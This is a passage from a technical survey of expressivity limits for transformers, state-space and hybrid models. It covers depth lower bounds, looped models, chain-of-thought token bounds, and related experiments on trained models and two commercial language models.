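2. After the first epoch, the last player can't tell which of the chosen tables is in the prompt. Its request to the holder of the employer table in the second epoch is therefore the same for all of them, and so is the reply.
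3. Group the employer tables by all the messages that their holder sends to anyone in both epochs, and keep the largest group, R.
4. Whichever table in R is in the prompt, the last player receives the same messages. It may find out in the second epoch that Ana's teacher is Ben, but then it has no epoch left in which to ask about Ben. It can be right every time only if all the tables in R agree on the employers of all the possible teachers in every year. R contains too many tables for that.

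Chen and colleagues call such a pair of sets an indistinguishable decomposition. The first set contains possible contents for the early part of the prompt, and the second contains those for the rest. For any choice from the second set, the players holding the later part have received the same messages whichever member of the first set is in the prompt. With more layers, the proof extends the decomposition by one table per epoch. Step 2 keeps this manageable because a single set of replies serves for all the chosen tables.

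The result is that a decoder with L layers cannot solve the L-step task if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/16ᴸ).

For a fixed number of layers, the width or the precision must therefore grow at least as fast as some power of the prompt's length. Adding one more layer removes this requirement, so an extra layer helps at any fixed depth. The exponent is tiny, however, and the table shows how long the prompt must be before the theorem applies to layers of GPT-3's size.

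| Layers | Hdp must exceed | Prompt length at which GPT-3's layers must fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(1/16) | about 10⁸⁵ tokens |
| 2 | n^(1/256) | about 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens |
| 3 | n^(1/4,096) | about 10²¹⁶⁸³ tokens |

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the theorem doesn't limit what a model can do on any prompt that could exist. These lengths are so large mainly because the proof makes each table enormously larger than the next. Real models may fail on much shorter prompts, but the theorem is not evidence that they do.

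The proof depends on the causal mask. Without it, every token could see the year from the start, and about 2 log₂ L layers would be enough for L steps. Proving a similar limit for encoders, which have no mask, would settle hard questions about circuits. Chen and colleagues consider circuits made of gates whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1, and show that an encoder with 6L layers can simulate any such circuit with L levels and s wires if Hdp is about (s/n)², at least when the weights may differ from position to position. A proof that 18-layer encoders need Hdp to grow like n^ε would therefore show that some task needs n^(1+ε/2) wires at three levels. In 2024, no useful bound existed even for three-level circuits of this kind with a number of wires proportional to n. OpenAI's November 2026 bound for general circuits also covers them, because a constant number of small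 gates per wire can replace each large gate, but it is too weak to give n^(1+ε/2).

Arunachalam and colleagues used the limit on decoders to compare transformers with quantum computers. They studied a version of the chained-lookup task that repeats parts of the input so that a quantum circuit, followed by a single AND gate, can solve it with depth that grows like log log n. Any decoder with a constant number of layers still needs Hdp to grow like a power of n.

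### A summary and a few retrieved tokens

In 2025, Tobias Schnabel and colleagues proposed a simpler way to count information, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). As Altabaa and colleagues describe it, one cuts the input in two at an arbitrary point and tries to compute the answer using only the later part, an *a*-bit summary of the earlier part, and *b* of its tokens. The choice of tokens may depend on the later part, but the summary may not. A task counts as easy if fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for every input length and every cut.

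| Task | What must cross the cut | Bits (a) | Tokens (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed lookup, with the position at the end | the requested item | 0 | 1 |
| PARITY | whether the number of 1s so far is even | 1 | 0 |
| S₅ word problem | the current order of the five objects | 7 | 0 |
| MAJORITY | the number of 1s so far | about log₂ n | 0 |

Every task a finite automaton can solve is easy in this model, since the summary can record the automaton's state. MAJORITY is hard because no fixed number of bits can hold a count that keeps growing.

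For these tasks, difficulty in the model is nearly the opposite of difficulty for transformers. Transformers learn MAJORITY readily but probably can't solve the S₅ word problem with any fixed number of layers. The model doesn't represent depth and allows unlimited computation on each side of the cut, so it doesn't capture the difficulty of tracking state. It also lets attention select tokens but not average over them. As Altabaa and colleagues note, no theorem shows that a transformer can simulate such an oracle, or that the oracle can simulate a transformer. A task that is hard for the oracle may therefore still be easy for a transformer.

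*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a related limit for Limit Transformers, an idealisation of transformers that keep working on inputs longer than those in training. Suppose Alice holds the first half of an input of 2N tokens and Bob the second half. If the model uses positions only in periodic or local ways, Bob can compute every vector in his half after receiving C log N bits from Alice, where C depends only on the model. Such a model cannot check whether the two halves are identical, because that takes about N bits. But log N bits are enough for a count, so this limit does not rule out MAJORITY.

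### What full attention adds to a recurrent state

A recurrent layer must fit everything later tokens need from earlier ones into a fixed-size memory, whereas full attention keeps a key and a value for every token. Sanford and colleagues compared the two on a task called sparse averaging. Each of N tokens holds some data and a list of q positions, and the model must return the average of the data at those positions. One attention head can do this if its query and key vectors have length about q, apart from factors that grow like log N. A recurrent network needs at least about N bits of memory, because any earlier item may still be needed.

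State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent networks with an especially simple update. At each token, a layer multiplies its state, a vector of d numbers, by a matrix and adds another vector. The matrix and the added vector depend on the layer's input at that token but not on the state. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extended the function-composition limit to one such layer. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) extended it to multiple layers in *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs*.

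In their version, the input gives the starting value first and then the tables in the order of use. An ordinary program can solve this easily by remembering the current value and replacing it when its entry appears in the next table. A single state-space layer can't work this way, because it would have to choose its update based on its current state. Its effect over a whole table is described by one matrix and one vector, or about d²p bits. Zubić and colleagues proved that L layers can compose L + 3 functions only if d²p is at least proportional to N/L³, where N is the number of entries per table. Writing out reasoning after the end of the input does not remove this bound. But K + 1 layers can compose K functions even if the state is a single number of about log N bits.

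For a fixed number of layers, this requirement grows in proportion to the length of the tables, which makes it much stronger than the limit for attention. Attention uses a token's query to select information from all earlier tokens, whereas a state-space layer produces the same summary of a table regardless of which entries are used later.

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, adapted the proof by Chen and colleagues to hybrids of full-attention and recurrent layers. The recurrent layers use linear attention, which replaces softmax with a function that lets the layer keep running totals. They proved that L − 1 full-attention layers cannot solve the L-step task even if 2^(3L²) linear layers follow each of them. For L = 2, one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 linear layers cannot solve the task, but three full-attention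 layers can. The proof works for so many linear layers because each passes only Hd(d + 1)p bits from one part of the prompt to the next, however many tokens the next part has.

The limit applies once n reaches (Hdp)^(4·16ᴸ), which is (Hdp)¹⁰²⁴ for L = 2 and again far longer than any real input, so it doesn't show that recurrent layers are of little use in practice. Even in theory, they help with other tasks, as in Steifer's hybrid, where a recurrent layer tracks a parity and attention fetches a bit.

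Ye and colleagues also considered sparse attention that compresses each block of B tokens into one vector and reads only a few selected blocks in full. For pair matching, one such layer needs Hdp to be at least about B log n, because any number in a block may have a match later. Full attention needs only one head with three entries of about log n bits. With 64-token blocks and a million tokens, this lower bound for sparse attention is roughly 1,300 bits, ignoring constant factors. The gap is not large, since a single head with 128 16-bit entries already exceeds that.

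*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) studies a single block with one full-attention layer and several recurrent layers, the pattern in Kimi K3 and Gemma 3. It proves that the block's capacity must grow at least like √n to compose two functions on n items. For an ordinary block, capacity is width × precision × (1 + the number of recurrent layers after the attention layer). The proof uses a number-on-forehead game with three players, each of whom sees all but one of the three inputs (the two functions and the starting value).

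The square root is a far stronger bound than n^(1/16ᴸ), but it is still weak at realistic sizes. A block with width 4,096, 16-bit numbers and three recurrent layers after the attention layer has a capacity of 262,144. If we ignore constant factors, the bound rules out composition only for tables with more than about 69 billion entries. Real models also stack many such blocks, each with another full-attention layer.

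Eitan and colleagues propose a way to do more lookups in one attention layer. If the list of mothers comes before the list of teachers, the entry "Ana: Ben" can attend to "Ben: Carla" in the same layer in which the question attends to "Ana: Ben". The question is then linked to the first entry and that entry to the second, but ordinary attention lets the question follow only one link. Their block follows m links and lets later layers read the keys and values it reaches. For any fixed m, it can compose m functions with constant width and depth and logarithmic precision, while composing m + 1 functions requires capacity that grows at least as fast as n^(1/(m+1)).

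In experiments with one to four hops, trained models with m hops were nearly perfect on compositions of up to m functions and struggled with longer ones. The existing hybrid designs that Eitan and colleagues tested struggled with any composition of more than one function.

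## How much depth must grow with the input

The limits on state tracking and chained lookups apply to transformers with a fixed number of layers. If the number of layers can grow with the input, many of these tasks become possible. The growth can be very slow because a single layer can merge many pairs of partial results at once.

Three objects start in the order ABC. The operation r moves the last object to the front, and s swaps the first two. The list r, s, r, r, s, r, s, s has eight steps, but the tree that puts the S₅ problem in NC¹ computes their combined effect in three rounds of merging neighbours. The table shows each merged rearrangement as the order it produces from ABC. For example, r followed by s turns ABC into CAB and then into ACB.

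| Round | Rearrangements that remain |
|---|---|
| Start | r, s, r, r, s, r, s, s |
| 1 | ACB, BCA, CBA, ABC |
| 2 | CBA, CBA |
| 3 | ABC |

Each half of the list reverses the order, so the whole list restores it. A list of a million steps takes only 20 rounds.

The same method works for every finite automaton. Each symbol defines a function from the current state to the next, and a sequence of symbols defines the composition of their functions. An attention head can fetch an earlier position's function, and the feed-forward network can compose the two by looking up a finite table. To find the state after every symbol, not just the last, each position reads from one step back, then two, then four. After three rounds, it holds the composed function for the last eight symbols.

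### Shortcuts to automata

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, turned this idea into a transformer. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence length. Their shortcut for an automaton with q states has logarithmic depth, vectors of length proportional to q, and feed-forward networks of width proportional to q².

Many automata also have shortcuts of constant depth. By a 1965 theorem of Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, any automaton can be built from simple parts. If the only parts needed are memory cells that some symbols reset and counters that wrap around, a fixed number of layers is enough for every input length. If the automaton contains something like the S₅ problem, a fixed number is enough only if TC⁰ = NC¹. Constant depth is not always the better choice, because the general bound on it grows like q² log q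 for an automaton with q states, which is about 1,700 for 20 states ignoring constant factors, and the required width grows exponentially with q.

Some automata need far less depth than the general bound. Suppose a robot moves left or right along a corridor and stays put when it hits a wall. Two layers can track its position in a corridor of any length, if the network can also compute maxima. The layers find the last time the robot was at a wall and add up its moves, left and right, since then. In a trained model, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that located the robot's most recent time at a wall.

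They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind, even for A₅ and S₅. Harder automata needed more layers, which may help explain why the four-layer models of Zhang and Li lost track so early. But training was unstable, and the solutions failed on longer sequences. On PARITY, they also failed on strings with an unusual number of 1s, probably because the models had learned to count the 1s and recall which familiar counts were even.

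### Logarithmic depth with one set of weights

The construction by Liu and colleagues needs different weights for each input length, and it omits the step that adds each layer's output to its input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed both restrictions for models with average-hard attention. For any finite automaton, they built a transformer that runs a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times on an input of length n, followed by nine final layers.

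Most of the block does bookkeeping. Because its weights never change, each position has to work out whether it should merge anything in the current round, and for this it needs to divide whole numbers. To divide 8 by 3, for instance, the model works as follows:

1. A head at each position i looks for a position equal to i/3. It finds an exact match only at multiples of 3, which the model marks.
2. Position 8 reads the nearest marked position at or before it, which is 6, and obtains the quotient 2.
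3. Positions 6, 7 and 8 all have this quotient. Position 8 counts them, leaving out the first, and obtains the remainder 2.

If each layer can have its own weights, those weights can encode the round number, and 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. A 32-layer model can then simulate a given automaton on up to 64 symbols, and an 80-layer model on up to 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal give higher figures, 107 and 440,000, because they don't round log₂ n up.

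Graph reachability also takes logarithmic depth. Let B(i, j) be true if a path of at most 2ˡ arrows leads from point i to point j. A path of at most twice that length exists exactly when B(i, k) and B(k, j) are both true for some point k. The model uses one blank token for each triple (i, k, j). In one layer, this token fetches B(i, k) and B(k, j). In the next, the token for (i, j) checks whether both were true for any k. Each doubling takes two layers, and the whole model needs 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n points.

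With this construction, 32 layers are enough for graphs of 128 points, and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. The 80-layer figure has little practical relevance because the construction needs n³ blank tokens for a graph of n points, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

Adding width is a poor substitute for these extra layers. A fixed-depth model with polynomial width stays inside TC⁰, as long as a simple procedure can generate its weights. So if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, tracking S₅ at every length would take more than polynomial width.

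Merrill and Sabharwal also measured the trade-off in trained models. They trained ordinary transformers, without repeated layers, on 100 million A₅ sequences of up to 1,024 steps. For each combination of depth and width, they took the best run and recorded the last step at which it was still at least 95% accurate. With a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the depth d needed for n steps was close to

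d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

With six layers and a width w between 128 and 1,024, the number of steps was close to

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7.

Doubling the number of steps thus takes about five more layers, whereas doubling the width adds only about seven steps.

| Layers | Width | Steps tracked, according to the fits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 9 |
| 6 | 512 | 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 30 |
| 12 | 512 | 55 |
| 24 | 512 | 313 |

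If the width formula held far outside the measured range, a six-layer model would need a width of about 700 trillion to match the 24-layer one. That extrapolation is based on only four widths, but depth has a clear advantage within the measured range.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the measured 4.8 layers per doubling are close to the 4 in their construction, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Their theorem shows that 4 layers per doubling are enough, not that a model needs that many. With 24 layers, the construction handles only 16 steps, while the trained models handled about 313. The measurements also do not support the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because transformers in earlier experiments also needed more layers for longer lists on a task inside TC⁰.

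### Layers as rounds of communication

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) relates the number of layers in a transformer to the number of rounds in which networked computers exchange messages. It uses a standard model of large data centres called massively parallel computation (MPC). Many machines share an input of n words, and each can store only about nᵟ words, for some δ below 1. In every round, each machine does any computation it needs on the words it holds, then sends and receives at most as many words as it can store. The model measures a method by the number of rounds it takes.

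A transformer can simulate a method with R rounds in R + 1 layers, with each token acting as a machine. Delivering the messages is hard because an attention head averages everything it attends to, which blurs several messages together. Sanford and colleagues spread multiple copies of each message over different parts of the vector, so that the receiver can recover all the messages from the average. This requires a width of about n^(4δ), so the result is useful only for δ below 1/4, where the width stays below n.

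Conversely, MPC machines can simulate L transformer layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. Each token has its own machine, each pair of tokens has a machine that computes its score, and further machines carry the vectors and add up the results. This takes about n² machines, and each needs somewhat more memory than the transformer's width times its number of heads.

In the MPC model, the S₅ problem needs only a constant number of rounds. If 1,000 machines hold 1,000 rearrangements each, every machine can combine its own and send the result to a single machine, which combines the 1,000 results. Altabaa and colleagues note that constant-round methods can solve everything in NC¹. This doesn't conflict with the conjectured limit on S₅, because MPC doesn't restrict what one machine can compute, whereas the TC⁰ bound assumes that the functions at each token are simple. MPC is therefore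 better suited to tasks that are hard because information has to be moved around.

Sanford and colleagues studied one such task, which repeats the step an induction head performs. Each hop goes from a token to the one just after the previous occurrence of the same letter. In the string decdbcaba, the a before the final a is at position 7, so the first hop from the end leads to the b at position 8. The next three hops lead to the c at position 6, the d at position 4 and the e at position 2, so the answer for four hops is e.

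A transformer does not have to make these hops one at a time. Two layers give every position a pointer to its next hop. In the third layer, each position reads the pointer stored at the position it points to, and so learns where two hops lead. The fourth layer does the same with the two-hop pointers:

| Position | One hop | Two hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | none |
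| 6 | 4 | 2 | none |
| 4 | 2 | none | none |

A transformer can follow k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, one head per layer and constant width. A recurrent network needs either k layers or a width that grows at least like N/k⁶, where N is the length of the input. The transformer can double the number of hops it covers with each additional layer because all the pointers are available at once. The chained lookups of Chen and colleagues prevent this doubling because they place items that the steps need at the end of the prompt.

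### One cycle or two

Whether fewer than about log k layers could be enough depends on a conjecture about MPC. Suppose n points form either one ring or two separate rings of half the size. Every point has two neighbours in both cases, so no small part of the graph reveals which case it is. An algorithm can tell the cases apart in about log n rounds by repeatedly doubling the distance explored from each point. According to the one-cycle-versus-two-cycles conjecture, nothing faster is possible with polynomially many machines that each store at most nᵟ words.

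If the conjecture is true, every transformer that solves the hop task needs depth at least proportional to log k, provided k grows like a power of N no greater than √N and the width times the number of heads stays below k^(1−ε) for some fixed ε. A similar bound holds for deciding whether a graph is connected. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends this to a large group of graph problems that MPC can solve in about as many rounds as connectivity. Logarithmic depth is enough to solve all of them and, if the conjecture is true, necessary.

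The conjecture was still unproved in December 2025, when *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) explained why a proof is so hard to find. Showing that the number of rounds must grow at all for even one problem solvable in polynomial time would separate P from NC¹. *Deterministic Massively Parallel Connectivity* (2021) calls the conjecture widely believed, but part of the support, as with TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, is that nobody has found a faster method.

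*New lower bounds for Massively Parallel Computation from query complexity* (2020) notes that the conjecture is known to be false in one stronger model, where a machine can use what it has just read to choose what to read next within the same round. This does not undermine the bound for transformers, because an attention layer computes all its queries before it reads anything.

Sanford and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 500,000 to 5 million parameters, on strings of 100 tokens over four letters. Each model had to handle every number of hops from 0 to 16. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8, and six for up to 16, as the formula ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 predicts. The attention patterns also resembled the pointers in the construction. These results are good evidence that training can find the doubling method. They do not test the conjecture, because it leaves constant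 factors open and so does not predict that five layers should fail at 16 hops.

### One more layer for one more block

Counting programs give a depth limit that does not depend on an unproven conjecture. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) covers softmax transformers with a causal mask and no position encodings. These transformers round every number to a fixed number of bits, except for the sums inside attention. The paper proves that, with k layers, they recognise exactly the languages that C-RASP programs can recognise with counts nested k deep.

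Yang and colleagues then defined a language Lₖ for each k, containing the strings made of k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. For example, aabbba is in L₃. A program for L₃ checks that the string contains an a, later a b, and later another a, but never a b, later an a, and later another b. Each check takes three nested counts. In the same way, k layers can recognise Lₖ. They proved that k − 1 layers cannot recognise it.

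The proof removes one layer at a time, much as Hahn's does. It represents a string as a path on a grid that goes one step right for each a and one step up for each b. An innermost comparison, such as "twice the number of a's is at most three times the number of b's", divides the grid along a straight line. A program has only a fixed number of such lines, so a large enough grid contains a large rectangle that none of them crosses. The proof then fixes the beginning of the string so that the path enters this rectangle, and the end so that it leaves. Inside the rectangle, the innermost comparisons keep the same truth values, so the program loses one level of nesting.

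Yang and colleagues choose a rectangle at the edge of the grid, so each removal adds only one block to the fixed beginning. Eventually a single level of counting is left, and it can't detect the order of the letters in the free part. For L₃ and two layers, the fixed beginning is a block of a's followed by a block of b's, and the fixed end is a block of a's. The whole string has three blocks if the free part is bbaa and five if it is aabb. The program gives the same answer for both strings, so it is wrong on one of them.

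The number of layers here grows with k, not with its logarithm, because these models cannot pick out a neighbouring token. If a head could read the previous token, every Lₖ would be easy to recognize, since the model could mark each change of letter and count the marks. For models with common position encodings, Yang and colleagues prove the same hierarchy using a different family of languages.

This limit is unusual among the known depth limits for softmax attention. It doesn't depend on a conjecture, unlike the bound for the hop task, and it compares models whose weights stay the same at every input length, unlike the communication bound of Chen and colleagues.

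In the experiments, the model read a string from Lₖ and had to decide after each symbol whether the string could end there. This is easier than recognising Lₖ, because the model never sees an invalid string. The theory predicts that d layers are enough for L with d + 2 blocks but not with d + 3. Yang and colleagues trained on strings of 201 to 250 symbols, tested on strings of up to 400, and counted a string as correct only if the model was right at every position.

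| Layers (d) | Accuracy with d + 2 blocks | Accuracy with d + 3 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 22% |
| 2 | 100% | 51% |
| 3 | 100% | 37% |
| 4 | 100% | 49% |
| 5 | 100% | 75% |
| 6 | 95% | 66% |
| 7 | 95% | 77% |
| 8 | 96% | 31% |
| 9 | 96% | 27% |

At every depth in the table, accuracy drops where the theory predicts. An accuracy of 75% on a task beyond the limit does not contradict the theorem, which only rules out a single model that is right at every length. The pattern was weaker at ten layers, where the models reached only 62% on 12 blocks even though a solution exists.

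### Reusing the same layers

A looped transformer gains depth by running the same block of layers several times, which takes more computing time but adds no weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's automaton and graph constructions already have this form. In their work on padding, they showed that with polynomially many blank tokens and about (log n)ᵈ passes through the block, such models recognise exactly the languages in TCᵈ. These are the languages that polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth proportional to (log n)ᵈ can recognise. The blank tokens act as the circuit's gates, and each pass evaluates the gates whose inputs are ready.

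With d = 1, this class contains the S₅ problem, Boolean formula evaluation, graph reachability and the recognition of context-free languages. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 10, so d = 2 means around 100 passes, ignoring constant factors. Together, the classes TCᵈ make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly, so looping of this kind cannot solve problems outside NC. Unless NC = P, no power of log n passes is enough to evaluate an arbitrary circuit, which may require working through n levels of gates in order. Nobody has proved that TC¹ is larger than TC⁰, so it is also only a conjecture that the first log n passes let a transformer solve more problems.

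Svete and colleagues showed that precision affects what looped models can compute, as it does for models of fixed depth. With a constant number of bits per number and a width of at least about log n, looped models recognise the corresponding class without majority gates, ACᵈ. They can still solve graph reachability in log n passes, because each step only has to detect whether some path exists. Svete and colleagues also found that giving each layer its own weights does not enlarge these classes, as long as a simple procedure can generate the weights.

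These results describe what looped models can represent, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on what they learn. In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025), a looped model was clearly more accurate than an ordinary one on sequences longer than those in training. But the test sequences had at most 17 symbols, too few to distinguish logarithmic growth from other kinds.

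In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) tested looped models on repeated polynomial calculations, the composition of state changes, and paths through a knowledge graph. The models could follow longer chains than any in training, but they became unreliable as the number of passes grew. One type updated a running state and a signal of its progress on each pass, and both deteriorated. In the other type, the state no longer passed reliably from one step to the next. Liang and colleagues also found that a model can succeed on longer chains by exploiting the structure of a task, without representing every intermediate state, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model carried out each step.

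*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) examines what happens when a block trained for a fixed number of passes runs for more. Its model for graph connectivity can cover paths of up to 3ᴸ arrows in L passes, which is 81 arrows after four passes and 243 after five. To reach longer paths with extra passes, the block must keep working in passes it never performed during training. The paper cites earlier experiments which found that recurrent networks can perform worse when run for too many steps.

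## How many written reasoning steps a task needs

Most language models gain serial depth by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate tokens that the model reads back before it answers. Within one forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The last layer's output determines the next token, which then enters the first layer on the next pass. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out about 50,000 layers of computation in sequence. However, with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each written token can carry only 17 bits from the top of the network back to the bottom.

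For PARITY, one bit is enough. The model keeps a running tally of whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. On the input 1101, it works like this:

| Pass | Latest tally | Input bit the model reads | Token it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | odd |
| 2 | odd | 1 | even |
| 3 | even | 0 | even |
| 4 | even | 1 | odd |

The next input bit is always the same distance back, so a head that reads a single token can fetch it. Unique hard attention can therefore compute PARITY with n written tokens, although it cannot do so in one pass with any fixed number of layers. The same method works for the S₅ word problem, where each written token is one of 120 possibilities, one for each order of the five objects. For chained lookups, the model writes down the result of each lookup, so k lookups take k tokens however long the tables are.

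### What each budget of steps allows

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results on how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write. The table combines these results for models with log precision.

| Written tokens for an input of length n | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only tasks in TC⁰ |
| proportional to log n | still only tasks in TC⁰ |
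| proportional to n | every finite-automaton task, including S₅, but probably not every context-free language |
| polynomial in n | exactly the tasks that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved the result for logarithmic chains in 2024. Counting the possible chains shows why it holds. If the model writes ten tokens and each is either "even" or "odd", there are 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check all of them at once, testing whether each token in a chain is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Each test is a single forward pass, so it needs only constant depth. With a fixed vocabulary and about log n tokens, the number of chains is polynomial in n, so the whole circuit stays in TC⁰.

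William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a transformer needs at most t written tokens to solve a task that a Turing machine solves in t steps. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, follows a finite set of rules to read and write one cell at a time on an unlimited tape. The transformer solves the task by simulating the machine, and Amiri and colleagues give a simple version of this simulation for hard attention. Each written token records the machine's current cell, its last action, and its new internal state. To find the symbol in the current cell, a head attends to the most recent token that recorded a write to that cell. If there is none, another head reads the original input. The feed-forward network then applies the machine's rules to determine the next token.

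A computer can also run a transformer for polynomially many passes in polynomial time, so chains of polynomial length solve exactly the polynomial-time tasks. These tasks include the dynamic programming problems that Guhao Feng and colleagues studied in 2023. Programs for these problems fill in a table in which each entry depends on earlier ones, and a chain of thought can write the entries one by one.

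The limit on linear chains depends on a conjecture about parsing. A transformer takes about n² steps to produce a chain of n tokens, so if linear chains could recognise every context-free language, they would give a quadratic-time parser, and no such parser is known. Leslie Valiant showed in 1975 that parsing takes essentially no longer than matrix multiplication, but no known method multiplies matrices in quadratic time either.

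### Blank tokens instead of written ones

Merrill and Sabharwal describe padding as a chain of thought in which every token is blank. Padding adds no serial steps, so a polynomial amount of it lets a transformer solve only the problems in TC⁰, whereas polynomially many written tokens let it solve every polynomial-time problem. Nobody has proved that the second class is larger than TC⁰.

For hard attention and PARITY, the gap can be proved without a conjecture. Hard-attention models compute only functions in AC⁰, and the average sensitivity of an AC⁰ function on m inputs is at most a power of log m. PARITY on n bits has average sensitivity n. If m is the combined length of the input and padding, then n can be at most a power of log m, so Amiri and colleagues conclude that no polynomial amount of padding is enough.

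About 2ⁿ blank tokens are enough for a transformer with hard attention to compute PARITY on n bits. Each blank token stands for one possible input string and uses attention to find a bit where the input differs from that string. Exactly one blank token has no such bit, and the last token reads the stored answer for its string. For 20 bits, this takes about a million blank tokens, compared with 20 written ones. The gap is specific to hard attention, since averaging attention can compute PARITY without any blank tokens.

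### Why hard attention needs long chains

The running tally takes n tokens, and one might hope for a shorter chain. Amiri and colleagues proved that no chain for PARITY can grow more slowly than n if the model uses unique hard attention. They extend the restriction argument from a single pass to a whole chain:

1. Fix a small share of the input bits so that, say, 90% stay free and every vector at an input position depends on at most c of the free bits.
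2. The first written token depends on the last input position. Fixing at most cL further bits, where L is the number of layers, settles all the vectors there and so settles the first token.
3. The first token now enters the next pass with a known starting vector. For each head in the first layer, find the position that could receive the highest score, and fix the bits that give it that score. This takes at most c bits and locks the head.
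4. Repeat this for every layer. With H heads per layer, at most cHL bits settle the next written token.
5. Continue to the end of the chain. A chain of M tokens, including the answer, costs at most cHLM bits.

If M grows more slowly than n, some bits of a long input are still free after the whole chain is fixed. Flipping a free bit changes the parity but not the model's answer, so M must be at least 0.9n/(cHL).

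The proof holds even with an unlimited vocabulary for the written tokens and different weights for every input length. A richer vocabulary doesn't help because a few input bits still determine each token. But the constant factor in the bound is very small. If c were 500, a model with two layers of eight heads would need at least 113 written tokens for a million bits, while the tally uses a million. The proof's value of c for a model of this size is more than 10⁵², so the theorem describes how chain length must grow but gives no usable minimum for any real input.

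The same method works for other tasks where fixing a small share of the input cannot determine the answer. The table gives lengths up to constant factors.

| Task | Shortest possible chain | Best known chain |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY of n bits | n | n, by keeping a tally |
| Middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers | n | n log n, by a Fourier transform |
| Median of n numbers | n | n, by listing the smaller half in order |
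| Reachability in a graph with V points and E arrows | E log V | E log V, by searching outwards from the start |

The school method of multiplication would take about n² tokens, so using the Fourier transform saves many tokens on long numbers. For languages that finite automata can recognise, hard attention either needs no chain of thought or needs one whose length is proportional to n.

These bounds do not apply to averaging attention. Multiplication and the median are in TC⁰, so an averaging model with enough blank tokens can compute both without writing any reasoning steps. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other model of attention allows much shorter chains that models can also learn in training.

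They also trained two-layer transformers with ordinary soft attention on strings of up to 500 bits. The models still learned PARITY when the chain contained only every second or third tally, but generally failed when it contained fewer. Blank tokens helped much less, even when they far outnumbered the input bits. The theorem does not explain why chains a quarter or a fifth of the full length failed, because it allows shortening by any constant factor. For reachability in graphs of 5 to 35 points, models that wrote out the search were perfect, while models that answered at once performed at chance level on all but very small graphs.

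### Token bounds from the prefix oracle

Tomlinson and colleagues use the prefix-oracle model to derive different bounds on how many written tokens a task needs. In this model, only a few summary bits and retrieved tokens can cross any cut in the input. With a new oracle producing each written token, MAJORITY and triple matching need at least about n tokens, and reachability needs at least about one per arrow in the graph.

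The proofs place many decoy tokens in the input so that the oracle always retrieves decoys. The other tokens then affect the answer only through the short summary. If there are more versions of those tokens than possible summaries, two versions that need different answers have the same summary. With a chain of thought, the two versions must be indistinguishable at every step, which takes more decoys. The input has room for enough decoys unless the chain's length grows in proportion to n.

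Composing k lookups takes only k tokens in this model. For triple matching, a chain of linear length is enough, because the transformer can write down, for each number in the list, what the third number would have to be, which turns the problem into pair matching. Counting in binary solves MAJORITY in at most about n log n tokens.

To get realistic upper bounds, Tomlinson and colleagues had to restrict the original oracle, which can do unlimited computation on each side of the cut. If the chain copies the input, one side of every cut contains a complete copy, so the oracle can solve any problem, even an undecidable one, with n + 1 tokens. The stricter version requires that an oracle of the same kind could also compute the summary.

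The two theories differ on which tasks are hard. PARITY needs no written reasoning steps in the oracle model, but with hard attention the number of steps grows linearly with input length. MAJORITY needs linearly many steps in the oracle model, but a single averaging head solves it in one pass, so that bound is not a limit on real transformers.

The oracle's predictions nevertheless matched the behaviour of two language models. Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the three tasks, with size parameters from 5 to 101 and 500 examples per size. With reasoning off or at its minimum, both models quickly fell to the level of guessing as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect at every setting, and its reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for MAJORITY and triple matching at size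 101, but was right on only about 75% of the larger MAJORITY inputs. On three tasks that are easy for the oracle, both models used far fewer tokens, and their token use often levelled off.

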